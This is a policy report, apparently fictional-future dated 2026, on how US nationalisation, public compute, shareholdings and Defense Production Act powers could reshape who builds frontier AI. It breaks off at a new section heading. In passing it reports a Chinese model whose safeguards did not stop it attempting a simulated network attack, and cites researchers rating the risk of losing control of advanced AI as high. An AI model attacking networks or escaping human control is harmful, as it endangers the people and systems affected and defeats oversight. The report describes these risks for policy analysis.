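# Government intervention in frontier AI: how nationalisation, public compute and state shareholdings could change who builds it

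## Who builds frontier AI now, and what can a government do to change that?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A small group of private companies, nearly all American, builds these models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, the AI business of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba compete with them. Government intervention in frontier AI means any measure a state can use to change who builds these models or to direct what the builders do. Some measures are mild, such as requiring companies to report safety tests. The most drastic is nationalisation, the transfer of a private company or its assets to state ownership.

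This report examines how these measures affect market structure, meaning how many firms supply a market, how large each is and how hard it is for another to enter. A state can act on four layers of frontier AI: the makers of AI chips, the owners of data centres, the labs that train the models, and the customers whose payments fund the next model.

### The supply chain

The AI supply chain begins with accelerators, chips designed for AI calculations. Nvidia and AMD sell them, Google and Amazon design their own, and Huawei makes them in China. Nvidia's stock-market value was $3.6 trillion in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Nvidia's four or five largest customers provided about half of its data-centre revenue between 2024 and 2026, according to company disclosures collected by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development.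 Any other bulk buyer, including a government, has to compete with those customers for chips.

The biggest buyers are hyperscalers, companies that own very large data centres and, in most cases, rent out computing. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). For the whole year, Amazon expects to spend $220 billion, Google $195–205 billion, Microsoft $170 billion and Meta $135–145 billion. The total is nearly three times the level of two years ago (Chang, 2026, *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*). Some of the money goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses, but AI explains most of the growth.

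This spending has concentrated compute, the processing power that developers use to train and run models. Epoch AI estimates that five US hyperscalers (the four above and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Everyone else, including Chinese firms, smaller cloud companies, SpaceX, universities and governments, owned the remaining 29%.

Governments once held a much larger share of AI computing power. In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) compiled a dataset of about 500 AI supercomputers and found that companies' share of total performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of world capacity, so the exact split is uncertain,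 but the shift towards companies is not in much doubt. Epoch AI reports that the total computing power of public clusters grew by a factor of 1.8 a year, while that of private clusters grew by a factor of 2.7. The newer ownership figures do not count governments separately, but they imply that the public share is at most about 29%, and the true figure must be well below that because many other companies own chips too.

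Labs, the organisations that train frontier models, mostly use computers they don't own. The table shows how much compute each of five labs used at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Compute is measured in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard AI chip of the preceding years.

| Lab | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Main source of compute |
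|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Rents from cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Parent company |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Rents from cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Parent company |

The intervals for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have been the larger. The five labs together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and OpenAI only 10–15%, by a separate Epoch AI estimate. So a government that wanted to supply another developer could in principle redirect existing capacity instead of building all of it. The share of compute outside the top labs may shrink, though, because their compute is growing faster than the world total.

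Customers provide much of the money for frontier AI. Anthropic's prospectus shows that the company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times its revenue a year earlier, and had 11,900 business customers each worth more than $100,000 a year (Tully, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Running its models for customers cost $2.4 billion in computing over those six months. Research and the development of future models cost $9.7 billion (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*), or about 60% of revenue. A new lab without such customers needs someone else, such as a sponsoring state, to pay a comparable bill.

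Investors pay for what revenue does not cover. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it floated on the Nasdaq exchange on 19 November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Reports of its value at the end of that day differ. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) gives $1.3 trillion, while ABC News gives about $1.75 trillion. Both used a price of about $97 a share, so they must have counted different numbers of shares, roughly 13 billion and 18 billion respectively. OpenAI does not plan to float until 2027.

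### Why entry is hard

People usually measure the cost of entry by the price of one training run. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) collects estimates of this cost for successive OpenAI models: about $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, $4–5 million for GPT-3, $60–100 million for GPT-4 and about $500 million for GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Grogan nonetheless argues that training cost is not a lasting barrier. The Chinese lab DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 at a reported training cost of under $6 million, and it matched or beat OpenAI's o1 at reasoning. OpenAI then used less computing for the first, most expensive stage of training GPT-5 than for the same stage of GPT-4.5, and got its improvement from later stages.

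This is good evidence that a follower can catch up with a known result cheaply, but weaker evidence that a newcomer can stay at the frontier, because a lab has to find out what works before it can train the final model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used most of its 2024 research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. The leading labs are also not spending as if frontier work were getting cheap. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Anthropic has signed leases and other deals that oblige it to spend $900 billion in the coming years, including $70 billion within twelve months, according to Ortutay (2026), *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation*.

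Such contracts also tie up capacity. An earlier count by Tully put seven of Anthropic's agreements at $630 billion, 70% of which the company cannot cancel. A newcomer has to find computing that nobody has reserved, or build it. Building is slow, and the scale a newcomer must match keeps growing. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. In March 2025 the leading AI supercomputer had about $7 billion of hardware. Pilz and colleagues calculate that, if the trend since 2019 holds, the leading one in 2030 will have $200 billion of hardware and draw nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

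Experienced staff are also scarce, and they can leave. Former leaders of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, and it was worth more than a trillion dollars five years later. Its flotation allows employees to sell their shares, which will make many of them millionaires, as Ortutay notes. A government laboratory on civil-service pay would struggle to compete with that. Researchers who have sold their shares also have little financial reason to stay with an employer whose new owner they dislike.

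Frontier models also become outdated quickly. Anthropic's revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 45% from the previous quarter, which was a slowdown for the company. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) attributes the slowdown largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with those of OpenAI and others, though he also mentions a possible seasonal dip. Many customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice, so a fall in relative quality affects revenue within a quarter. A state that buys or builds one excellent model will therefore have an outdated one fairly soon unless it keeps paying for successors.

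### From reporting duties to full ownership

The lightest measure is a reporting duty, which requires a lab to tell officials about large training runs, test results or security breaches. It transfers no assets and, unless compliance is expensive, does not change who builds frontier AI.

Purchasing gives a government more leverage, since a customer can set conditions or stop buying, but this leverage is weaker over a lab with many other customers. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and excluded it from government contracts, as Grogan recounts. The company had thousands of large commercial customers, and its revenue still rose from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second. A government contract could matter much more to a new lab with few other buyers.

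Subsidies lower a builder's costs through grants, tax relief or guaranteed loans. Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* models the economics of data-centre projects and concludes that the time it takes to get power matters most, although policy debate tends to focus on energy prices and tax incentives. If that is right, a government can help a builder more by speeding up its grid connection than by cutting its tax bill.

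Public compute means that the state pays for the machines, or for time on them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, uses the term for arrangements ranging from supercomputers in national laboratories to vouchers that researchers and firms spend with commercial providers. A state-owned machine adds an owner of compute, while a voucher sends public money to the cloud companies that already own most of it. Governments are announcing many such schemes. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, counts more new state-backed AI infrastructure projects in the first quarter of 2026 than in all of 2024, though this is a count of announcements and doesn't measure how much computing the projects will add.

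A shareholding, or equity stake, makes the state a part-owner with a claim on profits and sometimes voting rights. A golden share is a small or symbolic holding that carries a veto over certain decisions, such as a sale to a foreign buyer.

The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work without the government owning any of the company. ExoBrain's *The Pentagon goes to war with Anthropic* (2026) describes how the Pentagon threatened in February 2026 to use the act on Anthropic unless the company allowed unrestricted military use of its Claude models. Such an order can constrain a lab more in a few months than a 10% shareholding does over a decade, so the scale from light to heavy intervention is only rough.

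In a contractor-operated plant, the government owns the facility and a private company runs it. For frontier AI, that could mean a state-owned data centre where a private lab's employees train models under contract. The state would decide what the computers are used for, but the staff would still work for the lab.

The most forceful option is for the state to buy or seize the whole company. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), an essay on the website of the security writer Bruce Schneier, argues that the labs may never turn a profit but their staff and products are too useful to lose. The markets did not reject Anthropic in November 2026, when investors bought more of its shares than it had first planned to sell, at a price above its original range. Even at the lower estimate of its value, buying Anthropic on the market would cost almost twice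 what the four largest hyperscalers will spend on capital projects this year.

### Ownership and control

Owning a lab doesn't always mean controlling it, and Anthropic is an unusually clear example. Under the share structure described in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), public investors get one vote per share, while a company that belongs to the seven co-founders holds a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits. The filing also describes a trust, whose members have no financial interest in the company, that generally elects the majority of the board. A government that bought every share on the open market would therefore own the profits, but it would lack a majority of votes and could not choose most of the directors. A golden share would instead give the state a veto but almost none of the profits.

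A state that took full ownership of OpenAI or Anthropic would acquire the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever holds them run it) and contracts with staff, customers and cloud companies. It would get hardly any data centres, because the labs rent them, and in Anthropic's case it would inherit the obligation to pay for $900 billion of computing and infrastructure. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab pose another difficulty because each is part of a much larger company and shares its machines with other parts of the business.

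A government can gain some control over frontier AI without intervening in a lab. Grogan points out that a government which holds a model's weights can run it on its own terms, whatever the developer's usage policy, so he regards open-weight models (those whose weights anyone may download) as an instrument of state power. But holding the weights secures only the use of the current model, because whoever trains the next one decides what it can do.

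Soft nationalisation means growing state control over labs that stay privately owned. A government adds powers one at a time as its security worries increase. It might take a seat on a lab's board, station officials inside the lab, require security clearances for researchers and government approval for large training runs, or restrict who may buy access. None of these steps transfers ownership, but together they could leave the lab's managers with few large decisions to make. Those who expect the United States to go this way think it can meet nearly all its security aims by combining such powers, and would turn to full ownership only as a last resort. They cite the size of the companies, the legal and political resistance to a takeover, and the risk that a takeover would end the competition they partly credit for the American lead.

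The forecast depends on how frightened the government becomes. Legal and financial obstacles that normally seem prohibitive might not stop a president who believed that a lab was about to build a decisive weapon. It is also unclear how little state control still counts as nationalisation. Most industries report incidents to a regulator and many sell to the state, but nobody calls them nationalised. The term fits best where officials can overrule a lab's managers on what to train, whom to serve or what to release.

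### What to ask of each measure

A government measure can change who builds frontier AI in several ways. The most direct is by changing the number of builders. Merging several labs into one state project reduces that number, while a public computing cluster increases it only if a new developer can use the cluster to reach the frontier. A measure can also change the cost of entry separately. Vouchers for computing time make it cheaper to start, while a licence that requires military-grade security makes it more expensive, even if no existing lab closes.

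When a government reserves scarce chips, grid connections and data-centre space for one project, other projects cannot use them. A subsidy can have a similar effect if most of it goes to the five companies that already own 71% of the compute. Customers and staff can also leave in response to government intervention. Businesses that do not trust a state-run lab with their data can switch to a competitor at short notice, and researchers can join that competitor or start their own lab, as Anthropic's founders did after leaving OpenAI.

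## What pushes a government to step in?

Five pressures push the US government towards intervention: rivalry with China, the military value of new models, the risk that someone steals them, AI that speeds up AI research, and public anger over jobs and wealth. Most of these give officials a reason to want access to models, early information about them and a say over their release, but few give them a reason to own a lab.

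### Rivalry with China

This pressure depends on how far Chinese labs trail American ones. Researchers usually measure the gap as the number of months between an American model reaching a given level of capability and a Chinese model matching it. Epoch AI estimates that the gap averaged seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), both government bodies, also test models. The table combines assessments by CAISI (2026), results from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and UK AISI figures from The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The gaps for GLM-5.2 are the differences between its release date and those of the American models that CAISI found it to match.

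| Estimate | Model tested | Ability compared | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 | General | About 8 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| UK AISI in The Decoder, August 2026 | Best open-weight models | Hacking | 4–7 |
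| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

Chinese labs make the strongest open-weight models, so the open-weight rows are a fair guide to China's position. Together, the estimates suggest that China trails the United States by about half a year. They cover only released models, so the gap is larger if American labs are holding back better ones.

Other measures make the gap look smaller. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the shortfall in Chinese models' performance at 6% in June 2026, compared with 10–15% over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of about 3% by October. A gap of a few percentage points in average scores can hide a large difference on hard tasks. Kimi K3, which the Chinese lab Moonshot released in July,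 beat the best American models in a test of front-end coding, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described a jolt to Silicon Valley. The two government institutes then tested the model's hacking ability in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the best American models completed 28.5. On a set of 41 real software flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so about 20 times.

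The reason the gap narrowed is unclear, but it affects what a government should do. One possible cause is distillation, in which developers train a model on answers generated by a more capable one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into industry. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for China's progress, but two people familiar with Chinese developers gave as much weight to better engineering, algorithms and data.

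The gap may now be widening. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced American computing in overseas data centres. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it expects to put out major releases every year or more instead of every six months, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai has missed the planned November release of its next flagship, partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have become better at blocking distillation. These accounts come from anonymous sources, and Chinese labs have coped with a shortage of compute before. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and the Chinese lab MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

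If the restrictions work, the United States can extend its lead without intervening in its own labs. A narrow lead also makes a takeover riskier, since a reorganisation that delayed American labs by six months would erase it.

### Models with military value

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access only to selected technology companies and organisations responsible for critical software. UK AISI ranks the gains in hacking ability from Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, tested the same month, among the largest it has seen. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in April that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses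 was months away. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an outside review of the public evidence, was more measured. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them.

*Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, published in the Cairo Review in June 2026, treats the restricted release of Mythos as a turning point. It argues that by holding the model back, Anthropic conceded the central premise of state control, that some capabilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch. That seems right but incomplete, because a private lab restricted its own model and the state still got much of what it wanted without owning anything. By June, the National Security Agency, which handles US electronic espionage, was reportedly using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese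 networks, with Anthropic engineers working inside the agency.

Taking over a lab would also do little to keep such abilities secret for long. Kimi K3 completed the whole simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, against six or seven for the best closed models, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying. UK AISI regards the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders to fix weaknesses using the best closed systems before attackers get something similar. State control of every American lab would not lengthen that lag unless it also slowed Chinese developers. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly leave out open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

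### Theft of model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the finished model without paying for the research behind it. Distillation is slower because the copier has to train a new model, which cannot reproduce everything the original does. A successful theft could close a six-month gap in a day, so governments have more reason to care about lab security as the American lead grows.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts that the law should require labs to protect unreleased weights from hackers and from their own staff, and to report unauthorised access. It also notes that the federal government has classified intelligence and secure computing environments that no company can match. A government could share these with private labs, as it does with arms manufacturers. State ownership would not guarantee good security. *Dominating AI Requires Understanding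 AI* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the federal agency that protects civilian networks and infrastructure lost about a third of its workforce to budget cuts.

The public record contains much more about distillation than about stolen weights. Officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in July and publicly accused Chinese companies in September. Theft is still a serious risk because a single success could be enough, but so far it has shaped policy less than distillation has.

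### AI that speeds up AI research

Labs use their models to help develop the next ones. If this feedback becomes strong enough, progress could accelerate with less and less human work, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. A lead of a few months might then grow instead of closing, and a government might have very little time to react.

OpenAI reported early signs of this in June 2026, and Anthropic published an essay the same month on how close its models were getting. OpenAI argues that no single company should decide the pace of AI development, but its proposal leaves companies a good deal of freedom. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release and could recommend changes, but not block a release. A company that wants to avoid stricter control has an obvious interest in that arrangement.

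The evidence is hard to judge from outside. OpenAI acknowledges that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards self-improvement. Reviews tied to public release could also miss such progress, because a lab can use a model for its own research for months before selling it, or never sell it. Frazier and Rozenshtein recommend a quarterly government survey of labs' most capable models, including those used only internally. OpenAI suggests regular inspections by certified outsiders. Both measures would give the government earlier warning but no power to slow a lab down.

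### Jobs and wealth

Of the five pressures, only public anger has produced a prominent demand for ownership. On 2 June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time tax of 50% on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. A public fund would hold and vote the shares, appoint directors and pay dividends to citizens. Three days later President Trump said the government might take stakes in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had been privately suggesting a government stake to officials for some time.

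Demand for government intervention comes from both the left and the right. Many of Trump's supporters object to AI companies over lost jobs, copyright and the power of a few technologists. Alex Karp, who runs the data-analysis company Palantir, said he had been warning other technology leaders for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Opposition has also slowed or stopped some data-centre projects.

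The job losses behind the economic grievance are real, but their cause is harder to establish. Technology companies had cut more than 142,000 jobs in 2026 by early June, and employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 was about 20% below its 2024 peak. Several companies attributed their cuts to spending on AI. Karp accuses some of them of using AI as a flattering excuse for layoffs that had other causes, so their explanations probably overstate its effect.

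Shares would give the public some of the profits, but a tax on profits could do the same without making the state a part-owner. Sanders also wants the fund to have votes and board seats, though Anthropic's founders could still outvote it with their special share. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, objects that nationalisation would speed up a merger of corporate and state power and could end in Chinese-style social control.

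### Do private firms invest too little?

States have often funded strategic industries because private firms would not. Companies cannot keep all the benefits of basic research, and some projects are too large or uncertain for investors. This argument is weak for frontier AI because the four largest hyperscalers alone expect to spend around $730 billion on capital projects in 2026. Public money for more frontier training could displace private spending or take scarce inputs from it, an effect known as crowding out.

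Some kinds of research do fit the traditional argument. Frazier and Rozenshtein think the United States spends too little on research into how AI models work and how to test and secure them. A national commission called for $32 billion of non-defence AI research by fiscal year 2026, but actual investment was about a tenth of that. Private companies also invest about $23,000 in AI for each dollar allocated to the National AI Research Resource, a public programme that gives researchers computing time, though this is weaker evidence of underfunding because it compares all private AI investment with one small programme. More grants and a larger budget for CAISI would address the shortfall without the government taking over a lab.

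Security gives a stronger economic reason to intervene. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital, or a foreign state copies its weights, the lab bears only part of the damage, so it will tend to spend less on prevention than the country would want. Competition makes this worse, because a lab that delays a model to make it safer soon loses customers. But governments usually deal with this kind of problem through safety standards, inspections and liability for damage. Frazier and Rozenshtein also want the government to supervise agreements among labs on when to withhold dangerous models, with protection from antitrust law.

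State ownership would remove the profit motive, but a state racing China would have its own reasons to hurry. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, examine a US national project that races to build advanced AI. They expect it to limit terrorists' and criminals' access to dangerous models, but rate the risks of war and of losing control of the AI as high. They also consider today's light regulation very unsafe. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to frontier development.

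The argument over who decides how models are used has little to do with investment. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about permission to use an existing model, and more public funding would not have settled it.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast and the four triggers

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that Washington would become alarmed around 2026 or 2027 and that some form of government AI project would follow by 2027 or 2028. He thought labs, cloud companies and the government might form a joint venture, with the core researchers working at a secure site, and did not expect the state simply to seize the labs. Barnett and Scher based their national-project scenario partly on his account.

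Aschenbrenner's forecast of the mood has held up well. In June 2026 the president signed an order that set up a voluntary 30-day government review of new frontier models, and the government temporarily restricted access to Fable 5, Anthropic's public version of Mythos. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures". But in early December 2026 there was no joint project, the labs were still competing, and Anthropic had just sold shares to the public. Aschenbrenner's dates for a joint project have not yet passed, so it is too early to call that forecast wrong, but it looks less likely because the government has not begun to merge the labs' research or computing.

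The Cairo Review expects soft nationalisation instead, in three stages: reporting and testing, then permission for certain training runs or releases, and finally classified work with priority access to chips and power. Four triggers could push Washington to the stage of classified work or beyond it:

- **A capability threshold.** A model crosses a widely recognised line in hacking, biology, autonomous research or strategic planning, especially if its own developer calls general release unsafe. The Cairo Review considers Mythos an early case.
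- **Loss of visibility.** Officials learn of a major training run or a jump in capability too late, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- **Military dependence.** The armed forces come to rely on frontier models for hacking, targeting or logistics, and demand guaranteed access and the right to overrule the developer.
- **A geopolitical shock.** China makes a breakthrough, finds a large source of computing abroad, or combines frontier models with its military in a way that threatens the American advantage.

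Weaker versions of two of these triggers have already occurred, and the government did not take over a lab in either case. Mythos led to voluntary reviews. Chinese use of overseas data centres, which the Cairo Review lists as a possible shock, led to the November licensing rule. The triggers are also so loosely defined that an official could argue after almost any crisis that one of them had been met. They are more useful as a list of what frightens governments than for predicting when nationalisation will happen.

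### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Diplomacy could make a geopolitical shock less likely. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The US Treasury secretary said the two leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this (Voice of America, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*, 2026).

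An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. It could also weaken the suspicion, which the Cairo Review describes in both capitals, that the other country's labs are already arms of the state. The results so far are modest, and the new American chip rule took effect in the same week as the Shenzhen meeting. A more serious agreement might increase state control, because a government that promised to limit certain models would need to know what its labs were training and be able to stop them.

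Commercial considerations are a more consistent reason not to intervene. If foreign customers think Washington may suddenly restrict an American model, a Chinese open-weight model that they can run themselves becomes more attractive. The Cairo Review expects the Fable 5 restriction to have this effect. Each visible intervention could therefore reduce the revenue that keeps American labs ahead.

### When would ownership be necessary?

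Regulation can deal with most of the security problems if the government has enough skilled staff to enforce it. A rule also applies to every American lab, including new ones. Buying one lab would secure its weights and reveal its research to the government, but its competitors could continue as before. If the aim is to slow self-improving AI, the government has to control all the labs capable of it, and a general licensing law would do that more directly than buying them one by one.

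Military needs are harder to meet by regulation, because the state wants a company to do something for it. Ordinary purchasing works as long as the state has a choice of suppliers. In April 2026 it had that choice, since OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a jump in hacking ability similar to that of Mythos Preview. If one lab refuses a contract, officials can turn to another, and the refusal delays them by months at most. If a single lab moved far ahead, perhaps because its models were improving themselves, and then refused to work with the armed forces, the government would have no comparable supplier and a much stronger reason to compel the lab or take it over. Nationalisation therefore affects the number of frontier labs, but that number also affects how likely nationalisation is, because the state has less need to own any one lab when there are more of them.

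## What legal powers could the United States use over an AI lab?

Current law lets the US president put strong pressure on a lab but gives him weak grounds for taking one over. He can require a lab to put government orders ahead of its other work, stop agencies from buying its products and restrict foreigners' access to its models. In 2026 the government threatened to use the first of these powers against Anthropic and did use the other two. Taking ownership of a lab against its will would almost certainly need a new act of Congress.

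### The Defense Production Act, title by title

For more than seventy years, the Defense Production Act has contained no general power to take a company's property, though people often mention it as a route to nationalisation. Congress passed the Act in 1950 with seven titles but renewed only Titles I, III and VII in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. It let Title II, which allowed the president to requisition property, expire.

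Under Title I of the Defense Production Act, a federal agency can put a priority rating on an order, and the supplier must then fill it before any unrated or lower-rated order, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains in *Defense Production Act Lapse*. Wilful refusal is a crime, with a maximum penalty of a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. Title I also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities, which might mean telling a cloud company to reserve accelerators for a government project. Before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot meet its needs in a less disruptive way. Advanced AI chips could plausibly pass that test. Because OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, an allocation order could shift capacity from one developer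 to another without changing who owns either company.

Title III lets the government fund companies instead of giving them orders. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) lists the forms of support as loans, loan guarantees, purchases, purchase commitments and subsidies. President Trump used Title III in April 2026 to expand natural-gas capacity, and Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reports that money has since gone to a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. The government could use the same power to help supply electricity to data centres. But the sums are small compared with AI spending. The law caps the Title III fund's uncommitted balance at $750 million, about a thousandth of what the four largest hyperscalers expect to spend on capital projects this year. The Pentagon has asked for much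 more, about $30.4 billion for fiscal year 2027, but more than half of that is for chemicals, minerals, missiles and munitions.

Title VII contains several powers. One allows companies to make voluntary agreements with the government and each other, with some protection from antitrust law. In June 2026 Trump told the Pentagon to use such agreements to rebuild weapons stocks, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Taps Defense Act to Boost Stockpiles Worn by Iran War* (2026). Labs could use these agreements to share security methods or agree on when to withhold a dangerous model. Another power lets the government demand information from industry. In 2023 President Biden relied on the Act to make developers of powerful models report their safety tests and large compute clusters, according to the Cairo Review. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on whether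 the Act authorised it.

### Could the Act make a lab supply or retrain a model?

The government's case is strongest when it wants a model that the lab already sells. Commerce Department regulations generally require a company to accept a rated order for something it normally supplies. The company may refuse if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not meet its established terms of sale. A lab could argue that its usage policy is one of those terms. The government could reply that the exception covers matters such as price and payment, and the Commerce Department can also override a refusal. A court would probably uphold an order to deliver an existing model quickly, but it is much less certain whether the order could also remove the lab's restrictions on use.

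Ordering a lab to retrain a model is harder to justify, because the lab would have to make a product it does not sell. The nearest precedent is from March 2020, when Trump used the Defense Production Act to order General Motors to make ventilators for Covid patients, which it had never done before. But the company had already agreed to build them with a specialist manufacturer, so nobody tested whether the government could have forced it to start from nothing. A lab could also argue that its choices about what a model will say are speech, which the First Amendment protects from government compulsion. Even if the government won, it would depend on reluctant engineers whose work it could not easily check.

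The government might prefer to obtain the weights and retrain the model itself. That would avoid forcing anyone to write code, but it would raise a property question, covered below.

### Is the Act in force?

The main powers of the Defense Production Act will expire on 11 December 2026 unless Congress renews them again. They lapsed in October and November 2025. Two short extensions then carried them to 30 September 2026, and a stopgap spending law, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), moved the date to December. A few provisions do not expire, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). They include the rules on voluntary agreements, the protection from liability for companies that obey an order, and the government's power to review foreign takeovers.

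A reform bill, the DPA Modernization Act, would extend the main powers to September 2031 but limit Title I to national emergencies, natural disasters and public-health emergencies. A House committee approved it 41–0 in April, and Representative Warren Davidson's *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would add it to the annual defence bill. The new limit would not restrain a determined president much, since he can declare a national emergency himself.

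### The steel seizure case

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black's majority opinion held that a president needs authority from a statute or the Constitution, and that Truman had it from neither. Two statutes allowed seizures at the time, including the Defense Production Act under its Title II, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions.

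Later courts have relied more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who tied the president's power to what Congress has done:

- **Congress has authorised the action.** The president has his own powers and those of Congress, and a challenger is unlikely to win.
- **Congress has neither authorised nor forbidden it.** The outcome is uncertain and may depend on the urgency of events.
- **Congress has opposed it.** The president wins only if the Constitution gives him the power and leaves Congress no say.

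A president who seized a lab today could argue that Congress has been silent about AI companies. Opponents would answer that Congress once granted a power to requisition property and chose to let it expire. They would have the better argument, although judges might hesitate to overrule a president during a war. A late victory would also help a lab less than Truman's return of the mills helped the steel companies, because officials would still know any of the lab's research they had studied.

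The other seizure statute from 1952 survives in the Military Selective Service Act. It lets the president take possession of a plant, mine or other facility whose operator refuses certain priority orders for goods that Congress has approved exclusively for the armed forces. That condition fits ammunition much better than a general-purpose model. The government might try to use the statute for a model built only for military users, but seizing the lab's facility would gain it little if the lab rented its computers from someone else.

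### Paying for what the state takes

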